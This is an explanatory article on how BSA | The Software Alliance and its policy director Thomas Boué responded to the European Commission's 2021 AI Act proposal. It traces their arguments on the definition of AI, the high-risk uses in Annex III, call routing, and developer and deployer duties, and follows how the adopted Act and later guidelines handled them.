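# Thomas Boué and BSA's response to the European Commission's 2021 AI Act proposal

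## What did the Commission propose, and what did Boué say about it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft on 21 April 2021, and the Act became law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Parliament and the Council, where the governments of the member states sit, first had to agree on a text, and companies, campaigners and trade associations tried to influence them. Thomas Boué, head of European policy at BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association of software companies, welcomed the draft on the day it appeared. In August 2021, BSA asked for specific changes in a longer paper.

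Boué's statement is short and general, and it makes little sense without the draft he was welcoming.

### How the proposal worked

The European Commission's 2021 proposal, *Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the risk a use of AI poses. It would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities. High-risk AI systems would have to meet detailed requirements before anyone could sell or use them. Chatbots and some other systems would be subject only to a duty of disclosure. All other systems would face no new duties; eucrim's news notice *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act* gives spam filters as an example.

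None of this applied to software that was not AI, so the definition came first. Under Article 3(1) a program had to be able to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, in pursuit of goals that people had set. It also had to use at least one technique from a list in Annex I, which had three groups:

- (a) machine learning, including deep learning;
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems and inference engines;
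- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

Much ordinary software produces some kind of recommendation, so the definition's scope depended mostly on the list of techniques, which was broad. The Commission explained its choices in the *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), a study it published with the draft. It built on the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, because it considered that wording technology-neutral and likely to last. It added the list for legal certainty, so that companies could tell in advance whether the law applied to them. By the Commission's own account, most AI systems then in use were rule-based, so without group (b) the Act would have missed most AI in use. Article 4 let the Commission update the list as technology changed, provided that any new technique resembled those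 already on it.

The proposal's main duties applied only to high-risk AI systems. A forecasting tool that used Bayesian estimation could meet the definition of AI and still have no duties under the proposal. Article 6 set out two ways a system could qualify as high-risk.

The product route applied to AI that was a safety component of a product, or was itself a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex II, such as those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. It applied only if the product already needed a check by an outside body before sale. Article 2(2) exempted AI for cars, aircraft, trains and ships from nearly all of the Act and left that AI to the laws of those sectors.

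A system could also be high-risk under Annex III, which did not require a physical product. The annex listed particular uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. The employment uses included advertising vacancies, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, allocating tasks and monitoring staff. Credit scoring was also listed, with an exception for small providers who built a system for their own use. Under Article 6(2), any listed use made a system high-risk, regardless of how much danger that system posed in practice.

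Before choosing to list risky uses, the European Commission considered writing only general criteria into the law and letting each provider judge its own system. It conceded that this might catch risky uses missing from its list, but rejected the idea because companies would face uncertainty and cost in working out whether the rules applied to them.

The Commission also intended Annex III to change over time. Article 7 gave it the power to add uses by delegated act, a measure the Commission adopts itself under powers granted by a law. A new use had to fall within one of the eight areas and pose at least as great a risk as the uses already listed. When judging risk, the Commission had to consider factors including what harm such systems had already done, how many people they could affect, whether those people could opt out, how easily the outcome could be reversed, and how far existing law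 already dealt with the problem. Article 84 required the Commission to review the list every year.

This power let the Commission add uses but not delete them or open a ninth area. Either of those changes would have needed an amendment to the Act. In its impact assessment, the Commission promised that each addition would follow an assessment of its effects and a broad consultation, and that companies would have time to adapt. Article 7 sets out the criteria for additions but includes none of those steps.

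Last came the question of who does the work. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A deployer, which the proposal called the "user", is an organisation that uses the system in its work. Most of the heavy duties fell on the provider. It had to:

- run a risk-management process throughout the system's life;
- govern the training data and keep technical documentation;
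- build in logging, human oversight and adequate accuracy and security;
- put the system through a conformity assessment, the formal check that it meets the requirements.

The deployer had to follow the instructions, make sure that any input data it controlled suited the system's intended purpose, monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the logs. Under Article 28, the deployer took on the provider's duties if it put its own name on a high-risk system, changed the system's intended purpose or substantially modified the system.

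Under the proposal, a software firm that sold a supermarket chain a program for sorting job applications would have had to do everything on the list above. For this kind of system, the firm could have carried out the conformity assessment itself, and would then have had to enter the program in an EU database. The supermarket would have had to use the program as instructed and monitor it. The European Commission defended placing more duties on producers than on deployers by arguing that much of what makes a system trustworthy depends on its design, and that existing law on fundamental rights already bound deployers but left gaps for producers.

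### BSA and Thomas Boué

Most of BSA's members were in the position of the software firm in that example. BSA's August paper lists 31 members, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce, Adobe, Intel, ServiceNow, Workday and Zoom, but not Google, Amazon or Meta. Many of them sell mainly to other organisations. Workday's best-known product is software for personnel departments, which is close to the centre of what the employment entry in Annex III covers. Because the draft gave most of the work to providers, much of it would fall to companies like these. This explains which parts of the draft BSA cared about, though it does not make BSA's arguments wrong.

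BSA was based in Washington and operated in more than 30 countries, so the Act's reach beyond Europe also mattered to it. Article 2 covered providers anywhere in the world if they sold AI systems in the EU or if people in the EU used their systems' output. The association is now called the Business Software Alliance and describes itself as representing the enterprise software industry.

In April 2021, Boué was BSA's Director General of Policy – EMEA (Europe, the Middle East and Africa). He is now Vice-President and Director General, Policy – EMEA, according to Atlassian's speaker page, *Thomas Boué*, which lists AI governance first among his subjects. In both roles he has advised BSA's members on legislation and argued their case to European and national policymakers. BSA's own profile of him, which uses his earlier title, gives more prominence to security, privacy and intellectual property.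 In *Thomas Boué*, a first-person profile on BSA's site, he wrote that he joined in May 2009 after almost five years at a public affairs consultancy in Brussels, where he lobbied for technology and telecoms clients.

BSA's usual spokesperson on AI at the time was Matteo Quattrocchi, a senior policy manager, rather than Boué. Quattrocchi spoke for BSA in its press releases of September and December 2020, and the August paper lists him as its contact. Boué's only contribution to the debate over the draft recorded in these documents is the April statement.

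### What Boué said on 21 April 2021

The statement BSA (2021) issued that day consists mostly of three quotations from Boué. He began by saying that BSA was "pleased that the Commission has focused on high-risk uses" and, more importantly, on ensuring safeguards where AI carries significant risks, so that people still get the benefits. He called this "a sound approach and one that BSA has consistently advocated for".

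Campaign groups had asked the European Commission to ban predictive policing and some uses of AI in border control. The Commission refused, saying that such systems could be beneficial with proper safeguards. Boué endorsed the general reasoning that risky uses should stay legal, under conditions. He did not mention the practices that the proposal did ban.

Support for a high-risk focus was also an easy position for a business group to take. When the European Commission consulted the public in 2020, 42.5% of respondents favoured limiting new requirements to high-risk AI, and 30.6% had doubts about that limit. Small and medium-sized companies favoured it by 51% to 21%, and a clear majority of large businesses supported it. More civil society organisations opposed the limit than supported it.

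Boué also described the draft as "the first of its kind globally", for a technology still in development, and urged EU policymakers to work with international partners to avoid "drafting legislation in isolation". He did not name any partners or forums. Companies that sell the same software in many countries have reason to share this concern, since each new set of rules may require separate compliance work. The Commission had already drawn on international work on one point, by basing its definition of AI on the OECD's.

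Boué asked for "broad multistakeholder involvement" in both drafting and implementing the law. He argued that this would help the rules keep up with AI as it develops and remain "transparent, fair, and fit for purpose". BSA had already taken part in the Commission's 2020 consultation, which drew more than 1,200 contributions. His request was therefore probably about the next stages, namely the negotiations in Parliament and Council and the later updating of the rules, where the Commission's power to extend Annex III would be important.

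Boué ended the statement by saying that "building trust in AI is a shared responsibility" and that governments, companies and civil society must keep working together on systems that people use responsibly. He was talking about public confidence and cooperation, not about how the law should divide duties between providers and deployers. BSA had published its view on that question four months earlier.

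Boué did not mention the definition of AI, Annex I or Annex III. He did not discuss the Commission's power to add high-risk uses, the split of duties between provider and deployer, or legal certainty, and he asked for no change to any article. BSA addressed all these subjects in its public response in August, arguing among other things that the definition and parts of Annex III were too broad. Their absence in April is weak evidence of what BSA thought then, because a press statement issued on the day of publication could not be expected to cover a draft that ran to 88 pages before its annexes. Still, Boué's support for the focus on high-risk uses should not be read as an endorsement of the Commission's list of them.

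### Had BSA "consistently advocated" for this approach?

The claim about the high-risk focus is accurate, at least for the year before the proposal. In June 2020 BSA (2020) filed a submission on the Commission's White Paper, the policy document that had set out options for AI rules that February. In September BSA (2020) said it "strongly supports" the Commission's "risk-based and sector-specific approach". In December BSA published *AI for Europe*, a four-page position paper to which the April statement refers readers. BSA wrote in it that future proposals should focus on "high-risk scenarios" in which AI threatens fundamental rights, and that duties should depend on the degree of risk and the scope and severity of the possible harm. The preamble to the proposal contains much the same idea.

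A focus on high-risk AI doesn't settle how lawmakers identify risky systems or what they require of them. BSA had asked for something different from what the Commission produced on both questions, and had also asked it not to rush into legislation. BSA (2020) summarized the paper in a press release under the headings of evidence, risk and responsibility. The recommendation on responsibility, which would have put each duty on the party best placed to prevent the harm, became central to BSA's later argument about legal certainty. The recommendations on evidence and risk are the relevant ones to compare with Boué's remark.

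In *AI for Europe*, BSA asked for an in-depth study of how existing EU law applied to AI before anyone considered new legislation. It considered EU law already strong and largely technology-neutral, and in 2019 it had sent its own analysis of that law to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission. BSA said the Commission should look for gaps in existing law and propose a new act, whether or not it was specific to AI, only where nothing else would close them.

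The Commission did carry out such a study, but not in the order BSA wanted. Its impact assessment reviews EU law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights, product safety, liability and services, and compares several options, including a voluntary labelling scheme and separate rules for individual sectors. The study came out on the same day as the draft law, after the Commission had announced its plan to legislate, so BSA had no chance to use it to argue that a law was unnecessary.

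The European Commission admitted in the study that "robust and representative evidence for harms inflicted by the use of AI is scarce", because of a lack of data and of ways to monitor the technology. Waiting for better evidence, as someone who shared BSA's caution might suggest, would not have produced the data, since no one had a duty to collect it. The Commission instead started from a catalogue of 132 AI use cases, added others from the consultation and elsewhere, and screened them against its risk criteria. That is a reasonable method for a first list, though it rests more on judgement about possible harm than on a record of actual harm.

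In December 2020 BSA wanted regulation to cover a system only if a company both deployed it in a high-risk sector and used it in a way that created significant risks. BSA was backing the Commission's own approach from the White Paper. By April 2021 the Commission had dropped this test. It said broad sectors were "not really helpful" for finding risky uses, because document management in the justice system may be harmless, and a dangerous application may turn up in a sector that nobody considers risky.

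BSA had warned against treating whole sectors as high-risk regardless of what the AI does in them, and the proposal did not do so. The entry for the courts, for example, covered systems that help a judge research and interpret facts and law, not all software used in a courthouse. But the proposal also dropped the second half of the double test, at least as applied to individual systems. Once a use was in Annex III, a provider could not argue that its own product posed little risk.

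How much BSA lost by this depends on who would have applied the test, which the paper does not specify. If lawmakers had used it in advance, they would probably have produced a list of uses similar to Annex III but shorter. If each company had used it on its own products, the Commission's objection about uncertainty and cost would have applied. BSA believed the double test would provide legal certainty, but it did not explain how a company would know where "significant" risk begins.

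BSA also wanted the assessment of risk to take human involvement into account. It argued that when AI supports a human decision, the person's control "inevitably" reduces the risk to some extent, even for a system that meets both halves of the test. The proposal made no such allowance. Annex III expressly included systems that only assist a judge or an official examining an asylum claim, and the criteria in Article 7 for adding new uses did not mention human control. Article 14 instead required human oversight for systems already classed as high-risk. It also referred to the risk of automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on what a machine suggests. That risk is a good reason to doubt that human control "inevitably" helps, since a clerk who approves every recommendation adds little protection.

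BSA differed most from the Commission over using impact assessments in place of fixed requirements. It preferred a law that would set objectives and describe a process for developers and deployers to assess the risks of each high-risk system and document what they had done to reduce them. The model was the High-Level Expert Group's self-assessment checklist, which more than 350 organisations had tried. BSA thought that uniform requirements fixed in advance would add cost and could make it harder to reduce risk, because the right measures vary with the system and its setting. It considered such rules unsuitable for training data, record keeping, transparency, accuracy and human oversight.

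The proposal had an article on each of the five, and some of the wording was strict. Article 10(3), for example, required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", a standard large datasets rarely meet in full.

Still, the proposal allowed some flexibility. Article 9 required providers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks continuously, which is close to what BSA meant by an impact assessment. BSA had asked for such a process instead of fixed requirements, but the Commission proposed both. Under Article 8, what compliance required depended partly on the system's intended purpose. The Commission planned to leave technical detail to voluntary standards, and most providers of Annex III systems could check their own compliance.

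The Commission also considered requiring a separate assessment of a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights, like the one already used in Canada. BSA had in mind an assessment that would replace other requirements, but this one would have been added to them. The proposal did not include it. Article 29 only required deployers to use the provider's information in any impact assessment that data protection law already obliged them to carry out.

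## Which software and which uses did BSA think the proposal wrongly covered?

BSA wrote *AI for Europe* before there was a draft law. By August 2021 it could comment on specific articles and annexes, and the first of the four recommendations in its paper that month was to clarify and refine the proposal's scope and definitions. BSA thought that the definition of AI covered software that is not AI, and that parts of Annex III covered uses that pose no particular danger.

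### The definition of AI

BSA objected to groups (b) and (c) of Annex I, which cover logic- and knowledge-based approaches and statistical and optimisation methods. It wrote that some of these processes "may include software that is not always classified as AI". It did not object to group (a), machine learning. BSA gave no examples, but two would be a program that plans delivery routes using optimisation and a sales forecast based on a simple regression. Few people would call either of them AI, yet both produce predictions or recommendations with a technique on the list.

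BSA asked lawmakers to change Article 3(1) and Annex I so that "only software that is genuinely AI fits in the definition", but it offered no replacement wording. It suggested asking whether people "commonly" or "traditionally" consider something AI, but these are poor tests for a law because usage changes. Tradition also weakens the case for excluding group (b), because expert systems were a large part of what computer scientists meant by AI in the 1980s. They have a better claim to the name than most of group (c). A company trying to work out whether the law applied to it would have learned more from the Commission's broad list than from the word "genuinely".

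BSA also wanted the definition to leave out tools that are not AI themselves but that developers use to build AI. Software that was not AI already fell outside the Act, so the request, read literally, would change nothing. But many development tools use techniques from group (c), so they could count as AI under the definition. For example, a program that looks for the best settings for a neural network uses a search method. MathWorks, a BSA member, sells engineers software for statistics and optimisation.

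There is nevertheless a good argument for a broad definition. A lender that uses a hand-written points table can reject people as unfairly as one that uses a neural network, and the people rejected can't tell which the lender used. If the law covered only neural networks, lenders would have a reason to choose other techniques to avoid it.

The broad definition also added few duties. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) observed in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the definition captured some features of most software, but that every obligation on providers and users applied to a much narrower group of systems. Annex III therefore affected compliance work far more than Annex I did.

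Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius considered it a serious fault that the wide definition would have stopped national governments from restricting the sale of much software on which the Act placed no requirements. The proposal set out to harmonise the rules for all AI systems, including those it didn't regulate, and where the EU fully harmonises a field, member states generally can't add stricter rules of their own. The effect on national rules about the use of AI was less clear.

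That could be an advantage for a company selling the same program in 27 countries. The narrower definition BSA wanted would have left some software for national lawmakers to regulate, a trade-off BSA did not discuss.

Lawmakers dropped the list of techniques before adopting the Act. Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It still names logic- and knowledge-based approaches alongside machine learning, so lawmakers kept much of group (b), but the Act no longer names statistical and optimisation methods. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude basic data processing and some simple statistical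 prediction from the definition.

BSA got part of what it wanted on group (c) and less on group (b). It did not get an exclusion for development tools. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not the tools used for that work. The partial match does not show that BSA caused the change, because the new wording closely follows the OECD's definition, revised in 2023, and other associations had also asked for a narrower definition.

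### Scenarios instead of sectors

BSA argued that the Act should regulate high-risk "scenarios" rather than sectors. For example, employment is a sector, and using software to reject job applications is a scenario within it. The Commission had already listed uses rather than whole sectors, so BSA was in effect objecting that the Commission had described some of those uses too broadly. BSA singled out point 4 of Annex III, on employment, which it thought would cover many services that nobody normally considers high-risk.

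BSA asked Parliament and the Council to review the Annex III list against the criteria in Article 7(2), which it called "narrower requirements". BSA said the article explicitly required an in-depth analysis of the specific system and its sector, and a thorough risk assessment, before a use was added. In fact, the article only required the Commission to "take into account" eight factors when adding a use. It did not mention the sector or say how deep the analysis had to be, and it did not apply to uses already on the list. Applying the same criteria to the original entries is a reasonable idea, but it would have been a new requirement.

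BSA also wanted harm that a system had already caused to be "a guiding criterion", again citing Article 7(2). The article listed past harm as one of eight factors and gave it no priority. The same factor also covered "significant concerns" that harm would occur, if reports or documented allegations to national authorities supported them, but BSA did not mention this. Other factors included how severe the harm could become and whether the people affected were in a weak position relative to the system's user.

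A test that gives most weight to past harm works badly for new systems, because they have no record. It also works badly for harm that nobody notices. An applicant rejected by a program gets the same email as everyone else who is turned down and has nothing to report, and discrimination may become visible only when someone compares thousands of outcomes. The proposal's duties to keep logs and report serious incidents might have produced this evidence, but they applied only to systems already classed as high-risk. A use could therefore stay off the list because nobody was required to collect the evidence for adding it. But BSA did not ask for past harm to be a precondition, and a record of real injuries is relevant when lawmakers decide what to regulate first.

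The adopted Article 7(2) lists eleven factors. Past harm is still among them, paired with significant concerns and given no priority. A new factor, how far a person can override the system, is close to BSA's December 2020 request that risk assessments consider human involvement. The Commission can now also remove uses from Annex III. BSA had wanted all stakeholders to take part in reviewing any measure that broadened the annexes. That request no longer applied to the list of techniques once lawmakers deleted the list.

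### Routing phone calls

BSA gave the example of software for directing phone calls, such as "predictive behavioral routing", which could fall under the proposal's employment entry because that entry covered AI for "task allocation". BSA thought such software endangered neither people's health nor their fundamental rights.

The kind of call-centre routing BSA named was predictive behavioural routing. The software typically builds a profile of the caller from earlier contacts and a profile of each agent from how that agent's past calls went, then connects the caller to the agent it predicts will be the best match. This requires much more information than the simplest method, which sends each call to whoever has been free the longest and requires only information about which agents are logged in and idle.

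BSA's claim of no risk is close to right if calls go to the next free agent, but much harder to defend for behavioural routing. If the software sends the callers most likely to buy to the agents with the best sales figures, those agents earn more commission and their figures improve further, while their colleagues deal with the complaints. Predictions learned from past calls can also reflect how customers reacted to an agent's accent or sex, even if no one intended this.

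BSA said the services it had in mind would not concern "the public or customers". It did not mention employees, whom the employment entry is meant to protect.

The Commission justified the entry in recital 36 of the proposal by saying that these systems "may appreciably impact future career prospects and livelihoods". In Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI* (2021), a blog post published the same day as the proposal, a labour-law specialist called the high-risk label appropriate but the safeguards far from sufficient. Providers could assess their own compliance, and the EU had not consulted unions and employers' organisations on the point through its formal social dialogue. Several member states ban or severely limit technology for monitoring workers, and the specialist warned that the Act might override those laws and become a "ceiling" on protection instead of a "floor".

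The post is mainly about hiring, monitoring and evaluation, and does not discuss call routing. But software can't match callers to agents by past performance without evaluating the agents, so the post's concern about evaluation also applies to call routing. Neither BSA nor Wolters Kluwer's contributor offered data on how such routing had affected call-centre staff. The adopted Act addressed the worry about national law in Article 2(11), which allows member states to keep or introduce rules more favourable to workers.

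Lawmakers also rewrote the entry. Point 4(b) of the adopted Annex III covers AI intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". BSA had asked for this kind of clearly limited scenario, and the new wording covers some versions of its call-centre example but not others. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain no call-centre case, but their reasoning is easy to apply to one.

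The entry covers allocating work by punctuality, responsiveness to customers or performance ratings, but not by availability, location or a required professional qualification. One of the Commission's examples of a covered use is a law firm that distributes work according to a score based on billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails.

| How the system picks an agent | Likely result under adopted point 4(b) |
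|---|---|
| Whoever has been free longest | Not high-risk |
| Whoever holds a licence the call requires | Not high-risk |
| Any free agent in a team chosen by the caller's likely topic | Probably not high-risk, as only the caller's behaviour counts |
| Whoever's past ratings, sales or manner suit the caller | High-risk |

Routing by language would be harder to classify. Speaking Polish may simply be a job requirement, but the European Commission warns that a neutral criterion must not serve as a proxy for nationality or ethnicity.

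So the rewording removes ordinary call routing from the list but keeps behavioural routing, which BSA called harmless. Ordinary routing that only follows a fixed rule written by a person is probably not AI under the adopted definition, in which case Annex III would not apply to it anyway.

The adopted Act also has an exemption that the proposal lacked. Under Article 6(3), a provider can treat a system as not high-risk, even though its use is on the list, if the system is intended to do one of the following:

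- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform a preparatory task, such as compiling attendance records for managers who then make their own evaluations.

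The provider decides for itself whether it qualifies. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, says this requires a documented assessment and an entry in a public database.

This goes some way towards the case-by-case judgement BSA had wanted since 2020. It wouldn't help with behavioural routing, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The European Commission also reads the four conditions as exhaustive, so a provider can't argue separately that its product is harmless, as BSA did for call routing. Adding a human supervisor doesn't change the classification either, although the human role can help show that the software's task is only procedural or preparatory.

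### Safety components

AI could also count as high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, and BSA said the proposal's definition of "safety component" created uncertainty. The definition covered components that performed a safety function or whose failure endangered people's health and safety or property. BSA wanted the term to keep its meaning in the applicable product law.

Under the Machinery Directive of 2006, for example, a part was a safety component only if, among other conditions, its maker sold it separately and the machine could run without it or with an ordinary part in its place. A manufacturer that knew whether its part was a safety component under that directive would then have known the same under the AI Act. This was one of the paper's more practical requests, but similar software could have been a safety component in one product and not in another.

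The adopted Act kept its own two-part definition of "safety component". In recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers called the notion "crucial" to classification and wrote that it should be "targeted". The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* page keeps the two-part test and adds a clause to clarify it. The amendments to Article 3 begin with this definition, so the earlier definition of AI did not change.

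BSA (2026) was still pressing the issue on 23 July, the day before the amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal. It asked the Commission to treat AI as a safety component only where it has "a direct impact" on the health and safety of people or property.

### The guidelines and the delay

By July 2025, BSA was arguing mainly about how to interpret the adopted Act. Article 6(5) requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, with practical examples. That month, BSA (2025) asked the Commission to keep a system's intended purpose as the key test and not to treat AI as high-risk merely because it has several uses. BSA also asked that cybersecurity tools not be classified as high-risk just because they process sensitive data.

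The guidelines were due on 2 February 2026, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, and the European Commission published a draft on 19 May. The draft matches BSA's request by making intended purpose the "only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. This is weak evidence of BSA's influence, because the Act's phrase "intended to be used" already pointed to the same answer. Under the draft, the entry on monitoring workers also excludes systems that exist purely to protect property and company assets. This exclusion would probably apply to a security tool that watches staff accounts for intruders.

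BSA nevertheless told the Commission in July 2026 that several provisions of the draft could expand the high-risk category beyond what the Act provides. In particular, it objected that an AI component might become high-risk automatically when built into a larger system. The draft treats AI systems that together materially influence a decision about a person as one system, and a module that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption.

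BSA's concern is understandable for a supplier whose harmless component ends up in another company's recruitment software. But the European Commission wants to stop companies from avoiding the rules by splitting up a product. Without a rule against this, a vendor could split behavioural call routing into one program that scores agents and another that connects calls. The draft excludes functions that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

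When the consultation closed on 23 July, Borak (2026) reported in *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* that other business groups also complained that the draft could cover too many systems. The guidelines were still a draft in early December 2026. The final version will not bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice will ultimately decide what the Act means.

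The rules they interpret do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and dated 8 July, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

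One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies missed deadlines for the technical standards in April 2025 and again in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. IAPP reported that the late guidelines also helped speed the amendments through. More than 110 EU-based businesses were among those lobbying for a two-year pause. A provider of behavioural call routing therefore has until December 2027 before the high-risk requirements apply.

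## What did BSA mean by legal certainty?

In August 2021 BSA used the phrase "legal certainty" to ask for a definition of AI that excluded other software and for a clear division of duties between the company that develops a system and the one that uses it. It also asked for duties that companies could meet, one authority for each company to answer to, and time to adapt when the Commission extended the Act to new uses. These requests had the same aim, although BSA did not use the phrase for them.

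### Developers and deployers

BSA took its view of responsibility from data protection law. The GDPR, the EU's main law on personal data, separates the controller, which decides why and how to process data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller has most of the duties, but the processor must keep the data secure and follow the controller's instructions. In December 2020 BSA proposed treating the deployer of an AI system as an "AI controller" and the developer as an "AI processor". A bank that used an AI tool to score loan applicants would be the controller, and the company that built the tool would be the processor.

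The analogy does not fit general-purpose AI, which is built without one specific use in mind. A processor follows its customer's instructions, whereas a company that trains a general model chooses the data, the design and the tests before it has any customers. BSA accepted that the analogy needed "nuance". It also conceded that developers are often better placed to describe what a system can and cannot do, and left deployers to assess the risks of a particular use and tell people that AI was involved. It added that businesses should be free to divide duties between themselves by contract.

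In August 2021 BSA restated the idea as a principle that the greatest responsibility should fall on whoever determines the purposes and means by which a model "is trained and/or used". But with general-purpose AI, one company usually decides how to train the model and another decides how to use it, so the principle applies to both.

BSA complained that Article 28 of the proposal, written for systems that were already high-risk, did not clearly cover a deployer who gave a high-risk purpose to a system that had no particular purpose. BSA thought developers might have to meet every requirement in case a customer did this, or forbid it by contract. It also thought they might acquire the high-risk duties retroactively. It asked lawmakers to add a category to Article 28, so that anyone who used, trained or modified general-purpose AI in a way that made it high-risk would become the provider. The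 original developer and companies that supplied pre-trained models, data or software tools would not be providers.

Suppose a firm sells a general text-analysis model, and an employer trains it further on old personnel files to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use under Annex III. The three versions of the law would treat the firm and the employer as follows.

| Version | Provider of the ranking system | What the model firm must do |
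|---|---|---|
| The proposal | Probably the employer, but Article 28 did not cover the case | Unclear; a recital expected suppliers to cooperate |
| BSA's request | The employer | No provider duties |
| The adopted Act | The employer | Give information, technical access and other help, unless it has ruled out high-risk uses |

Under the proposal, the employer probably met the general definition of a provider, because it had developed a system for its own use. Its status would have been less clear if it had only typed instructions into the model. Article 25 of the EU AI Act, which replaced the proposal's Article 28, removes most of this doubt. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system, "including a general-purpose AI system", so that it becomes high-risk is now its provider, and the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system.

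BSA therefore got its main request, but on the condition that the original provider cooperate with the new one. In July 2026 the European Union specified that this cooperation includes providing adequate technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores this restriction still becomes the provider, but has no right under that paragraph to the original provider's help.

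### Who is best placed to reduce the risk?

BSA relied on a sentence in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, which said duties should fall on whoever is best placed to address a risk. This principle supports BSA on one important point, because the firm that supplies a model cannot know that a customer is using it to rank applicants unless the customer says so. The same model could sort complaints or summarise reports, so a risk assessment makes little sense without a known purpose.

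If the model learned from text in which most engineers are men, it may rank women lower for engineering jobs. The employer, by contrast, can discover this by testing the rankings but usually can't inspect or repair the original training data. Teichmann (2026) argues in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that duties should be assigned according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Developers control the training data and built-in safeguards, and can foresee general risks such as toxic output. Deployers control who uses the system, for which tasks, and whether a person checks the results. On this view, the party best placed to act varies by risk, which is a good reason not to assign every duty to one company.

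Those who wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI also argued for dealing with problems early in development. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) report in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that Parliament wanted to do this for problems such as language bias, whatever the final use. Otherwise, every customer would have to look for the same flaw, and most would be less able than the developer to fix it.

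Some risks have no responsible deployer. Gstrein and colleagues note that people can use general-purpose AI to write phishing messages or help with ransomware attacks. Rules that depend on the deployer don't prevent this misuse, because criminals won't carry out a conformity assessment. A developer can at least build in safeguards and test whether they work.

These are good arguments for giving developers some duties. They don't show that every general-purpose system should meet all the requirements for high-risk AI, which was the outcome BSA most feared.

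### The campaign over general-purpose AI

Governments in the Council first moved towards BSA's position and then away from it. A text from the Slovenian presidency in late 2021 left general-purpose AI outside the Act until someone gave it a purpose that the Act covered. The French presidency proposed deleting that language in May 2022, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). The replacement text covered general-purpose systems "which may be used as high risk AI systems" and applied some high-risk duties to them.

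On 27 September 2022, BSA led ten associations in a joint statement urging the EU institutions to reject proposals to include general-purpose AI and to keep to a risk-based approach (BSA 2022). The Council's agreed text included general-purpose AI anyway. In BSA's response of 18 November, *EU AI Act Should Maintain High-Risk Approach to Advance Digital Transformation* (2022), Matteo Quattrocchi called its inclusion "more problematic" than the unclear definition of high-risk AI. He objected to high-risk obligations for systems that customers could use for many low-risk purposes.

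OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and complete exclusion became much harder to defend. In June 2023, Parliament added rules for the underlying models to its version of the Act. That September, Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023) reported that BSA had joined a letter asking negotiators to focus on high-risk uses and avoid strict requirements for general-purpose systems.

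BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (November 2023), signed with five other associations, no longer asked lawmakers to leave general-purpose AI out. The associations opposed new copyright requirements and special categories for "highly capable" or "high impact" models, arguing that the proposed criteria for these categories had no clear link to the risk of the systems people would build with the models. But they wanted the Act to "formalize a mechanism" for model providers to share information with deployers, including on capabilities and limitations. This was consistent with BSA's 2020 remark that developers often know these things better, though BSA had not asked for a binding duty of this kind in August 2021.

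Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after a 36-hour session. Articles 51 to 56 of the adopted Act deal with general-purpose AI models. Under Article 53, a provider of such a model must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that build the model into their own systems the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
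- publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from parts of this. Providers of models with "systemic risk" (broadly, the most capable models) have further duties under Article 55, whether or not the models are open-source. They must evaluate and adversarially test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack.

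BSA and its co-signatories got the information duty they wanted but lost on copyright and the special category. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The signatories' objection to this kind of measure was reasonable, since the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what customers will do with it. Gstrein and colleagues also thought the threshold "overly precise" compared with the vague criteria around it. Still, a number gives developers more legal certainty than a general test of risk would, because they can count their training operations and know in advance whether the presumption applies.

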